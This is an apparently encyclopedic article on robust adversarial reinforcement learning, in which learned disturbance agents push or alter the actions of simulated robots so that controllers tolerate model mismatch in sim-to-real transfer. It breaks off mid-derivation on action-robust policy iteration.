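# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning with learned disturbance agents

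## Simulated training, model mismatch and zero-sum games

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains robot controllers in simulation so that they still work when the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one. It uses two learned control programs, or policies. The protagonist learns the task, such as walking, and later runs on the robot. The adversary acts in the same simulator and earns reward when the protagonist does badly. Depending on the version, it can push the robot, alter its motor commands or change physical properties such as mass. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues named the method in 2017. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classes it with the techniques that accept a simulator's errors and try to make the policy tolerate them.

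### Policies, returns and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning treats control as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition function $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a robot on flat ground, as Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, explain, the state is the position and velocity of every link of the body. The action is usually a set of joint torques or target joint angles. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

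$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[R]$. This expectation depends on the transition function, so $J$ measures a policy's return under particular dynamics. Doubling the robot's mass, for example, changes $J$ for the same policy.

In policy-gradient training the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates which direction in parameter space raises the expected return, and takes a small step that way. The standard form of the estimate is

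$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_t\Big]$$

where the advantage $A_t$ is how much better things went after action $a_t$ than they do on average from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable. An adversary can learn by the same procedure with the sign of the reward flipped.

Four algorithms recur in this literature:

- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far one update may shift the policy's action probabilities.
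- PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets a similar effect more cheaply, by clipping the quantity that the update maximizes.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy with a single action per state, using a second network that estimates the return of each action.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions random.

TRPO and PPO are on-policy, meaning they learn only from fresh episodes of the current policy. DDPG and SAC are off-policy and reuse stored experience, so they need fewer episodes. Ha and colleagues report that legged-robot researchers still mostly choose PPO because they care more about final performance than the number of samples.

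### How simulators differ from hardware

Samples are much easier to collect in a simulator than on a robot. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous running, with worn parts, falls, and a person standing by to reset the machine. According to Ha and colleagues, the simulator Isaac Sim produces nearly a million state transitions per second. Researchers therefore train a policy in simulation and then try to use it on a physical system, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

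The trouble is model mismatch, the difference between the dynamics of the training simulator and those the policy meets in use. The equation of motion that Bao and colleagues give for a legged robot shows where errors can enter:

$$M(q)\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = S^{\top}\tau + J_c(q)^{\top}\lambda + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $q$ is the robot's configuration, $M$ its mass matrix, $h$ the effect of gravity and the body's rotation, $\tau$ the motor torques, $\lambda$ the contact forces, and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ any outside push. The matrices $S$ and $J_c$ map the motor torques and contact forces onto the joints. A wrong link mass or center of mass causes errors in $M$ and $h$, so the policy learns the wrong torques for keeping its balance. The long chain of links in a two-legged robot amplifies small errors like these.

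Most simulators get the motor term wrong because they treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. In a real motor, the voltage must first build up a current, which smooths and delays the command. Policies trained without this lag tend to be too aggressive or badly timed. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) splits the motor error into two parts. Wrong inertia and damping change how strongly and how quickly the joint responds to a command, while friction, external load and cogging (the uneven pull of a motor's magnets) act as an extra torque. An adversary that applies forces can imitate the extra torque directly, whereas an error in the joint's response depends on what the robot is doing.

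Delays also arise in sensing. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a project on robot hands with touch sensors, measured how long after a touch the policy received the signal, and built that delay into the simulator.

Contact is probably the hardest part of the physics to simulate accurately. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes the error to simplified surface shapes and missing material properties, which keep the computation tractable. Training usually takes place on rigid, flat ground, and Bao and colleagues note that the resulting policies fail on carpet or grass. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators also often underestimate friction. The motor commands may then be too weak to get the robot moving at all.

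Optimization makes these problems worse, because a policy can earn a high return by exploiting the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, which is the difference in a given policy's return between them. A policy that tolerates errors can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is poor, so a perfect simulator isn't necessary.

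### The MuJoCo tasks

Most experiments on adversarial training take place only in simulation, using a handful of standard tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). The open-source library Gymnasium distributes these tasks, and its *MuJoCo* page lists eleven, four of which are relevant here.

The inverted pendulum is a pole hinged to a cart. The policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. According to Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* page, the episode ends once the pole tilts more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

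Hopper is a one-legged robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, driven by three joint torques. Under the defaults on Gymnasium's *Hopper* page, the reward at each time step is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode stops when the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or leans more than 0.2 radians, and otherwise after 1,000 steps (8 simulated seconds). A Hopper that stood still for the whole episode would therefore collect about 1,000 points. Walker2d adds a second leg, for a total of seven body parts and six torques.

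HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged running body with six driven joints. Its reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for torque, with no bonus for staying upright, and according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, an episode never ends early. A push that topples Hopper makes it lose all later reward, while the same push only reduces the distance HalfCheetah covers, so equal disturbances can affect their scores very differently.

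All these bodies move in a vertical plane, so they can't fall sideways. Researchers imitate model mismatch by training in the nominal environment (the simulator at its default settings, with no disturbance) and then testing with changes such as a heavier torso or a more slippery floor. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Gymnasium documents several versions of each task, and training performance changed between versions 4 and 5 for most tasks, though not for HalfCheetah.

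### Domain randomization

The most common defense against model mismatch needs no adversary. In domain randomization, the policy trains on simulator parameters drawn at random from chosen ranges. Write $\xi$ for a list of parameters such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution they come from. The objective, in the notation of Muratore and colleagues, is then an average over simulators:

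$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

The hope is that the real robot will be like one more draw from $p(\xi)$ for the policy. The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995, Nick Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and moved the resulting controllers to a real robot.

In a much-cited demonstration, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a seven-jointed Fetch robot arm to push a puck across a table to a target. They drew new physical parameters at the start of each simulated episode and kept them fixed until the end, while sensor noise and the time between actions varied at every step. They randomized 95 parameters over wide ranges. Each link's mass, for example, ran from a quarter to four times its default, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty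 times. Training used about 100 million samples and took 8 hours on a 100-core cluster. At 0.04 seconds per action, collecting that many samples on one real arm would take about 46 days of uninterrupted operation.

They compared simpler feedforward policies with a recurrent policy, whose memory lets it infer the dynamics from what has just happened. None of the policies were trained on the real arm.

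| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory, randomized | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Feedforward with last 8 steps, randomized | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Feedforward, randomized | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Feedforward, not randomized | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

The last two rows are the fair test of randomization because they use the same network, which scores 0.67 with randomization and 0 without it. The trial counts are small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The score rises further, to 0.89, with memory.

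Peng and colleagues also retrained the memory policy with one source of variation switched off at a time. Its success rate on the real robot fell from 0.89 to 0.29 with a fixed time between actions, to 0.25 without sensor noise, to 0.48 with fixed puck friction, and to 0.64 with fixed link masses. For this task, varying the time between actions and adding sensor noise mattered more than varying the link masses.

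That dependence on the choice of parameters is the method's weakness. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, observe that randomization usually leaves out static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it moves at all. Policies trained with conventional randomization performed badly on their real robot, whose joints had unexpectedly high friction. Ranges that are too narrow can also exclude the real robot's values, and Bao and colleagues warn that overly broad ones can make the task unlearnable or the policy needlessly cautious. Such caution is called over-conservatism when it lowers return under likely conditions.

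Randomization can include pushes as well as parameters. DeepWalk, a walking policy for the two-legged NimbRo-OP2X robot, was trained under random shoves, and the real robot could then withstand disturbances. But random shoves don't target the policy's weaknesses, and the objective is the average reward across simulators. A policy that scores 1,000 in 99% of simulators and 0 in the rest averages 990, so it ranks above one that scores 950 in every simulator, even though it fails completely in 1% of them. Giving more weight to such rare failures requires a different objective.

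### Zero-sum games and the worst case

A zero-sum Markov game is a Markov decision process with a second player. In each state, the protagonist picks an action $a$ and the adversary picks a disturbance $d$, and the next state depends on both. The protagonist receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. $J(\pi,\nu)$ denotes the protagonist's expected return when it follows policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\nu$.

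A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. For the adversary, that is the $\nu$ which makes $J(\pi,\nu)$ as low as possible for the given $\pi$. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. The max-min objective,

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\,J(\pi,\nu),$$

selects the policy whose return against the worst permitted disturbance is highest. The word "permitted" carries a lot of weight here: with no limit on its force, the adversary could flatten any robot, and every policy would look equally bad. Adversary strength is the name for that limit.

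Reversing the order gives the min-max value, $\min_{\nu}\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\nu)$, which can differ from the max-min value. One example is a robot that must brace for a push before it comes. The cells give the protagonist's return.

| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Brace left** | 10 | 2 |
| **Brace right** | 4 | 8 |

Suppose first that both players must choose deterministically. If the protagonist commits first, bracing left guarantees a return of only 2 and bracing right guarantees 4, so max-min is 4. If the adversary commits first, the protagonist can get 10 against a push from the left and 8 against a push from the right, so min-max is 8. Each player therefore does 4 points better by moving second. No cell is a Nash equilibrium, because one player can always do better by switching. If the robot braces right, the adversary does best to push from the left. The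 robot then does best to brace left, the adversary to push from the right, and the robot to brace right again.

If both players can randomize, a protagonist that braces left one time in three expects 6 against either push. An adversary that picks each side half the time limits the protagonist to an expected 6 whichever way it braces. Max-min and min-max are therefore both 6, and these two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values agree in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices, and Lloyd Shapley extended the result in 1953 to discounted Markov games with finitely many states and actions.

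For a robot, the order is usually max-min because engineers fix the policy before the disturbances occur. In this example, a deterministic policy can guarantee at most 4, so guaranteeing 6 requires a randomized policy.

The same worst-case reasoning applies when the physics is unknown. An uncertainty set contains the dynamics or disturbances that a policy is meant to be robust to. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition function may be any member $P$ of an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. Solving the process means finding the policy that achieves $\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi,P)$.

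Control engineers had a worst-case theory of their own well before deep reinforcement learning. H-infinity control, which dates from the 1980s, starts from a disturbance signal $w$ and an output signal $z$ that ought to stay small, typically the tracking error together with the control effort. The energy of a signal is its squared size summed over time. The designer looks for a controller that guarantees, for a system starting at rest and for every disturbance of finite energy,

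$$\sum_t \|z_t\|^2 \le \eta^2 \sum_t \|w_t\|^2 .$$

The number $\eta$ bounds how much the system can amplify a disturbance: with $\eta=2$, the output never has more than four times the disturbance's energy. This too is a zero-sum game, in which the controller minimizes $\sum_t(\|z_t\|^2-\eta^2\|w_t\|^2)$ and the disturbance maximizes it. The second term penalizes the disturbance's energy. For linear systems, the controller can be computed directly by solving matrix equations. A walking robot is far from linear because its feet strike and leave the ground, and the worst disturbance for it generally has no such formula, which is why methods try to learn it.

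## Forces applied by a learned adversary

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya trained an adversary by trial and error to find the worst disturbance for a simulated pendulum. Their conference paper appeared in 2000 and a journal version in 2005. They call the protagonist the actor and the adversary the disturber.

### Morimoto and Doya's disturbance agent

Morimoto and Doya began with model error. When a model predicts one state and the real system reaches another, the result is the same as if an outside disturbance had pushed the system off its predicted course. This disturbance depends on what the system is doing, unlike random noise. A pendulum that is heavier than its model, for example, lags behind the prediction every time the motor swings it upward.

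The H-infinity bound $\eta$ also covers disturbances caused by model error, which feeds the output back into the system as a disturbance. If the ratio of the disturbance's size to the output's size is below $1/\eta$, where size is the square root of energy, any signal shrinks each time it goes round this loop and the system stays stable. This is the small gain theorem. A controller with $\eta=2$ therefore tolerates any stable model error whose equivalent disturbance is less than half the size of the output, however large the output gets.

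To bring this into reinforcement learning, Morimoto and Doya added a price for disturbances to the reward:

$$q_t = r(s_t,a_t)+\eta^2\|d_t\|^2$$

The protagonist maximizes the accumulated $q$ and the adversary minimizes it. Each push adds $\eta^2\|d_t\|^2$ to $q$, so a push helps the adversary only where it reduces the reward by more than that. Lowering $\eta$ shrinks this penalty, and if $\eta$ is too low, no protagonist can withstand the pushes.

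In the version that needs no model of the dynamics, both players add small random noise to their outputs. A third learned function, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each state. If the outcome is better than the critic estimated, the protagonist shifts its output in the direction of the noise it just added, and the adversary shifts its output away from its own noise.

Near the upright position, a pendulum is almost linear, so the equations of H-infinity control give the exact solution. The learned controller and the learned disturbance both came close to this solution over 300 trials, although learning started from a hand-designed controller that could already keep the pendulum up. For the harder task of swinging the pendulum up from below, Morimoto and Doya trained controllers on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested them on a 3 kg pendulum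 with a coefficient of 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the ordinary one failed. On the original pendulum, however, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings.

That controller relied on a model of how forces enter the dynamics. In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto also tried the model-free version on the swing-up. It coped with a much smaller change, to a mass of 1.3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.2, but its ordinary counterpart failed under the same change. He trained the two players in turns because when both explore at once, it is hard to tell whose action caused the outcome.

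Morimoto also varied $\eta$ in the model-based version and recorded the heaviest pendulum that each controller could swing up after training at 1 kg.

| $\eta$ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heaviest pendulum (kg)** | 2.50 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.70 |

Cheaper disturbances in training gave more tolerance of extra mass, as the theory predicts. At 0.60 the benefit had almost gone.

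The last test used a simulated robot with three links and two motors that had to stand up from the floor. The adversary could apply up to 10 newton-meters of torque and the protagonist up to 24. With the hip friction used in training, the ordinary controller stood up in 27 of 100 attempts and the robust one in 17. With six times that friction, the ordinary controller stood up in 11 of 100 attempts and the robust one again in 17. With so few attempts, chance could explain either gap, but this is the pattern to expect from over-conservatism.

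### The 2017 algorithm

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach with deep neural networks and TRPO. It also replaced the penalty on disturbances with a fixed limit on the adversary's force.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" uses forces because nobody can list every parameter that might differ between a simulator and the real world. A force can stand in for many of them at once. Higher friction, for example, acts like an extra force opposing the motion at the point of contact. Nobody can try every possible force either, so the paper trains an adversary to find the damaging ones. It presents this as approximating CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of cases. EPOpt, an earlier method, pursued the same objective by sampling physical parameters.

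Training runs as follows:

1. Give both policy networks random initial parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary and run a batch of episodes with both players acting. At each time step, both policies receive the state $s_t$. The protagonist outputs an action $a_t$ and the adversary a force $d_t$, and the simulator computes the next state and the reward $r_t$ from all three.
3. Keep the triples $(s_t,a_t,r_t)$ and use them for one TRPO update of the protagonist. Do this $N_\pi$ times, with fresh episodes each time.
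4. Freeze the protagonist and run new episodes. Keep the triples $(s_t,d_t,-r_t)$ and use them for one TRPO update of the adversary. Do this $N_\nu$ times.
5. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of iterations is complete, then discard the adversary and keep the protagonist.

While one player is frozen, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the opponent as part of the environment, so a standard algorithm such as TRPO works without modification. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to that adversary's forces. Alternating updates can be unstable, though, and Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that very large forces make this worse.

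The designer chooses where the adversary pushes. Pinto and colleagues used four of the MuJoCo tasks already described, plus Swimmer, in which a three-link chain with two driven joints moves through a viscous fluid.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Center of the pole | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer | Center of the body | 3 |
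| Hopper | Foot | 2 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 4 |

The adversaries learned sensible tactics. When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm because the cart could have recovered by slowing down. In Hopper, the adversary held the robot back in mid-air and, when the robot was on the ground, pulled the foot upward to reduce its grip.

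### Results on the MuJoCo tasks

The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method, from different random starting points, because ordinary training on a task like Walker2d often fails to produce a stable gait. Both players used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

They first tested the policies in the nominal environment. Averaged over the 50 policies, adversarial training scored higher on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, and the two methods did about equally well on the pendulum. The best single policy from each method gives a less one-sided picture (mean return ± one standard deviation):

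| Task | TRPO | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The best policy trained with the adversary scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d than the best policy trained without it. The best policies were about equal on the other tasks, so the higher average on Hopper and Swimmer must come from fewer bad training runs. This is an advantage for anyone who can do only a few runs.

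Training against an opponent raised the score even when there was no opponent, which is still odd given that Morimoto's robust controllers did worse in the conditions they trained in. One possible explanation is that the pushes supplied useful hard cases. Another is that the two sets of policies had different amounts of practice. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations (100 for the pendulum, 500 for the other tasks), but an iteration of the adversarial method contains $N_\pi$ protagonist updates, and Pinto and colleagues give no value for $N_\pi$.

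Next, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The policies from adversarial training held up better than the TRPO policies. As the researchers point out, the adversarially trained policies had an obvious advantage because they had already trained against similar adversaries, while the TRPO policies had trained without any.

The most direct tests of model mismatch changed the physics and used no adversary. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pole and of the other robots' torsos from defaults of 4.89 for the pole, 6.36 for HalfCheetah, and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d. They also varied friction for the three robots that touch the ground. They left out Swimmer because its performance hardly depends on mass or friction. The TRPO policies' returns fell sharply as friction moved away from its training value. The adversarially trained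 policies' returns fell less, and these policies also handled changes in mass better. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, they outperformed the TRPO policies across most combinations of mass and friction.

All of these experiments ran in simulation, with the same physics engine for training and testing. The baseline policies had trained without any variation, so the results show that training with disturbances beats training without them. Pinto and colleagues did not compare their method with random pushes or domain randomization, so their experiments can't establish whether the disturbances need to be learned.

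### Whether a force can stand in for model error

Pinto and colleagues argue that a policy which is robust to all disturbances will also be robust to changes in the test conditions. Taken strictly, the argument needs three premises:

1. The mismatch between the simulator and the robot is equivalent to some force added in the simulator.
2. The adversary's permitted forces include that force.
3. Training finds the permitted force that lowers the protagonist's return the most.

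If all three are true, the real robot's dynamics are equivalent to another adversary that is no worse than the learned one. The policy's return against the learned adversary is therefore a lower bound on its return on the real robot.

The first premise is mostly a matter of algebra. Take the equation of motion for a legged robot given earlier, and suppose the real mass matrix is $M+\Delta M$ and the real gravity and rotation term is $h+\Delta h$. Moving the errors to the right-hand side gives

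$$M\ddot q+h = S^{\top}\tau+J_c^{\top}\lambda-(\Delta M\,\ddot q+\Delta h).$$

The left side is the simulator's model, and the last term on the right is the equivalent force. Errors in the contact forces or the motors add further terms of the same kind. The formula assumes that the force can act on every joint and on the body as a whole. Because it contains the acceleration $\ddot q$, the equivalent force depends on how the robot moves.

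For example, a simulator might give a cart on a frictionless track a mass of 1 kg when the real cart's mass is 1.25 kg. A 10 N force accelerates the simulated cart at 10 m/s² but the real one at only 8 m/s². An adversary could also reduce the simulated cart's acceleration to 8 m/s² by pushing back with 2 N, if its cap allows that much force.

| Command (N) | Simulated acceleration (m/s²) | Real acceleration (m/s²) | Equivalent force (N) |
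|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The equivalent force is always a fifth of the command, in the opposite direction. An adversary capped at 1 N can match it only for commands up to 5 N, so the cap excludes some of the disturbances that matter. At a command of 10 N, the adversary can at most make the cart behave as if its mass were 1.11 kg. The cap also allows disturbances that an error in the mass could not cause, such as a 1 N push when the command is zero.

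A limit on the ratio between command and disturbance fits this case much better. By the small gain theorem, a controller designed for the 1 kg cart will also be stable on the real one if its commands are always less than five times the size of the disturbance that causes them. Morimoto and Doya viewed model error this way. The fixed cap of 2017 is simpler to use with a neural network, but it does not depend on the command.

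Delays are harder to cover with an adversary's force. Suppose commands range from −10 N to 10 N and reach the real motor one time step late. If the policy switches from full power forward to full power backward, the simulator applies −10 N at once while the real motor is still applying 10 N. Covering this 20 N difference requires an adversary with a cap of 20 N, twice the motor's maximum. That adversary could cancel every command and still have at least 10 N left to push with at every step, so no policy could do the task. The real delay is far milder because the disturbance depends on how much the policy changes its command. A policy that changes its command by only 1 N per step would experience a disturbance of 1 N.

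A smaller limitation is that the adversary in the 2017 algorithm receives only the state, while the cart's equivalent force depends on the command at that instant. The adversary can learn which command to expect in each state if the protagonist behaves almost deterministically, but it can't match its force to each command if the protagonist's actions are quite random.

Where the adversary pushes also matters. Hopper can move in six independent ways (three for the torso in its vertical plane and one for each joint), and a two-component force on the foot can't reproduce the effect of a heavier torso on all six. Such a force can imitate a change in friction better, because friction acts at the foot. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* treats the second premise as a general weakness of such methods.

 

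According to this 2022 paper, earlier adversarial methods all assume that someone has already chosen and tuned the set of disturbances so that a policy robust to the whole set will perform best when deployed.

Even so, the Hopper and Walker2d policies became more tolerant of heavier torsos after training with pushes on the feet alone. The strict argument doesn't predict this. A looser explanation is that the pushes put the robot into many awkward states, and practice at recovering from those states helps no matter what caused them.

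Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, found that forces also work as a substitute for parameter errors on a physical robot arm. They trained policies for reaching, pushing and sliding in a simulator that applied random forces to the arm and the objects. These policies transferred at least as well as policies trained with domain randomization, and the method was easier to set up because it required choosing 7 to 13 force ranges instead of 31 to 67 parameters. Because the forces were random, the result doesn't show that a learned adversary is needed.

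Valassakis and colleagues also note that random forces don't reproduce sensor noise or delay, so one variant of their method added those separately. They further note that random forces don't give the policy a fixed change in the dynamics to adapt to. A policy with memory can learn to detect such a change, such as an arm that is heavy for the whole episode, but only if it trains on errors that persist.

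The third premise concerns the adversary's training. Write $\hat\nu$ for the adversary that training actually produces. Then

$$J(\pi,\hat\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\nu}J(\pi,\nu),$$

with equality only if $\hat\nu$ is as damaging as any permitted adversary. Gradient-based training of a neural network doesn't guarantee that. If the adversary is mediocre, the protagonist's return against it may be higher than its return on the real robot, and the supposed floor is no floor at all. Training a new adversary against the frozen protagonist, as Pinto and colleagues did, is a tougher check because the target no longer moves. But it still gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

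*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of check on five adversarial methods, including a SAC version of the 2017 algorithm. Against newly trained adversaries, the 2017 method had the second-highest average return on two of four MuJoCo tasks and the third-highest on the other two. Only the paper's own method beat it on every task. The rankings are uncertain because each average covers five training runs and the results vary widely. On the Hopper standing task, for example, the 2017 method averaged 153 with a standard deviation of 112.

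## Adversaries that change the policy's actions

The 2017 method requires the designer to choose where on the body the adversary pushes, and it requires a simulator that accepts such forces. An adversary that interferes with the protagonist's motor commands avoids both requirements, because the training program can alter a command before passing it to the simulator. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two such adversaries and sets the strength of each with a single number, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1.

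### Replaced actions and blended actions

Write $a$ for the protagonist's action and $\bar a$ for the adversary's. Both come from the same range, so the adversary can order anything the motors can do. In the probabilistic model, a weighted coin toss at every time step decides whose action the robot executes:

$$a^{\text{exec}}_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha\\ \bar a_t & \text{with probability } \alpha\end{cases}$$

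In the noisy model, the robot executes a blend of the two at every step:

$$a^{\text{exec}}_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\,\bar a_t$$

With $\alpha=0$, both models reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning. Otherwise the protagonist pursues the max-min objective.

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to abrupt events, such as someone shoving the robot, and the noisy model to a constant opposing force, such as when the robot is heavier than modeled.

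The second comparison works well for the cart discussed earlier, whose mass is 1.25 kg in reality but 1 kg in the simulator. An adversary with a fixed force cap could imitate the extra mass only for small commands. In the noisy model with $\alpha=0.2$, if the adversary outputs zero, the applied action is $0.8a$, and the simulated cart accelerates exactly as the real one does. If it outputs $-a$, the applied action is $0.6a$, as if the cart weighed 1.67 kg. The model can't imitate a lighter cart at full power because the blended action never exceeds the motor's limit.

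The comparison with a shove is less exact, because a shove lasts much longer than the adversary usually keeps control. A time step in Hopper lasts 0.008 seconds. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary keeps control for 1.1 steps on average, or about 9 milliseconds, so the protagonist mostly trains against frequent, brief disturbances. A shove lasting a tenth of a second covers about 12 steps, and the chance that the adversary controls 12 given steps in a row is one in a trillion.

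Both adversaries are limited to what the motors can do. For example, while Hopper is in the air, a push on the torso changes the path of its center of mass, but no combination of joint torques does.

### Which model needs a random policy

The average executed action is the same in both models, $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. The models differ because return is usually nonlinear in the action, so the return from the average action isn't the average of the returns.

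Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from executing action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting both players follow their policies. In the probabilistic model, the expected return from a step is

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,Q(s,\bar a).$$

Only the first term contains the protagonist's action, so the protagonist should pick the action with the highest $Q$, whatever the adversary would do at that step. It doesn't need to predict the adversary's action or keep its own unpredictable. The game therefore has a deterministic optimal policy, and max-min equals min-max even when neither player randomizes. The earlier example of bracing for a push lacked this property because the push and the brace acted at the same time.

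The protagonist and adversary also act at the same time in the noisy model, where the expected return is $Q\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a\big)$ and doesn't split into separate terms for $a$ and $\bar a$. Tessler and colleagues use a problem with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action to prove that the protagonist may need to randomize.

Take $\alpha=0.5$, so that the robot executes $(a+\bar a)/2$. If the protagonist always plays the same $a$, the adversary answers with $-a$ and the reward is 0. Suppose instead that the protagonist tosses a fair coin between +1 and −1. The adversary must choose $\bar a$ without seeing the result, and the expected reward is

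$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{1+\bar a}{2}\Big)^2+\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{-1+\bar a}{2}\Big)^2=\tfrac14+\tfrac{\bar a^2}{4}\;\ge\;0.25.$$

No policy can guarantee more than 0.25, because an adversary that always plays 0 limits every protagonist to at most that reward. In the probabilistic model, by contrast, always playing 1 earns a reward of 1 half the time and at least 0 the other half, so it averages at least 0.5.

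The cost of a fixed action is smaller at $\alpha=0.1$, the value that Tessler and colleagues later chose for their experiments, but it doesn't vanish:

| $\alpha$ | Noisy model, best fixed action | Noisy model, fair mix of +1 and −1 | Probabilistic model, fixed action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

### The probabilistic model as a robust decision process

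The probabilistic model is a special case of the robust Markov decision process. Suppose the adversary follows a policy $\nu$. The protagonist then faces an environment with the transition function

$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,p(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\,p(s'\mid s,\nu(s)),$$

and with a reward mixed in the same way. Each possible $\nu$ gives one such environment, and together these environments form the uncertainty set. The set is also convenient to work with, because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in the others. An algorithm can therefore find the worst case state by state.

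The designer defines this set by choosing $\alpha$, without listing masses or friction coefficients. But as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't cover every kind of disturbance. Every environment in the set follows the nominal dynamics with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step. A heavier robot departs from these dynamics at every step, so it generally isn't in the set, and the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover it. Whether training on replaced actions helps with mass errors has to be tested experimentally.

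### Policy iteration and its deep version

For the probabilistic model, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that provably reaches the Nash equilibrium when the number of states is finite. Starting from any adversary $\nu_0$, it repeats three steps:

1. Hold the adversary $\nu_k$ fixed and find the protagonist's best response $\pi_k$. Any exact solver for ordinary reinforcement learning will do.
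2. In each state, find the action with the lowest $Q$ for the current pair of policies. Call the resulting adversary $\nu'$.
3. Move the adversary part of the way there: $\nu_{k+1}=(1-\beta)\nu_k+\beta\nu'$, with a step size $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

Let $V_k(s)$ be the expected return of the pair $(\pi_k,\nu_k)$ from state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ the return at equilibrium. The largest error over all states then shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round:

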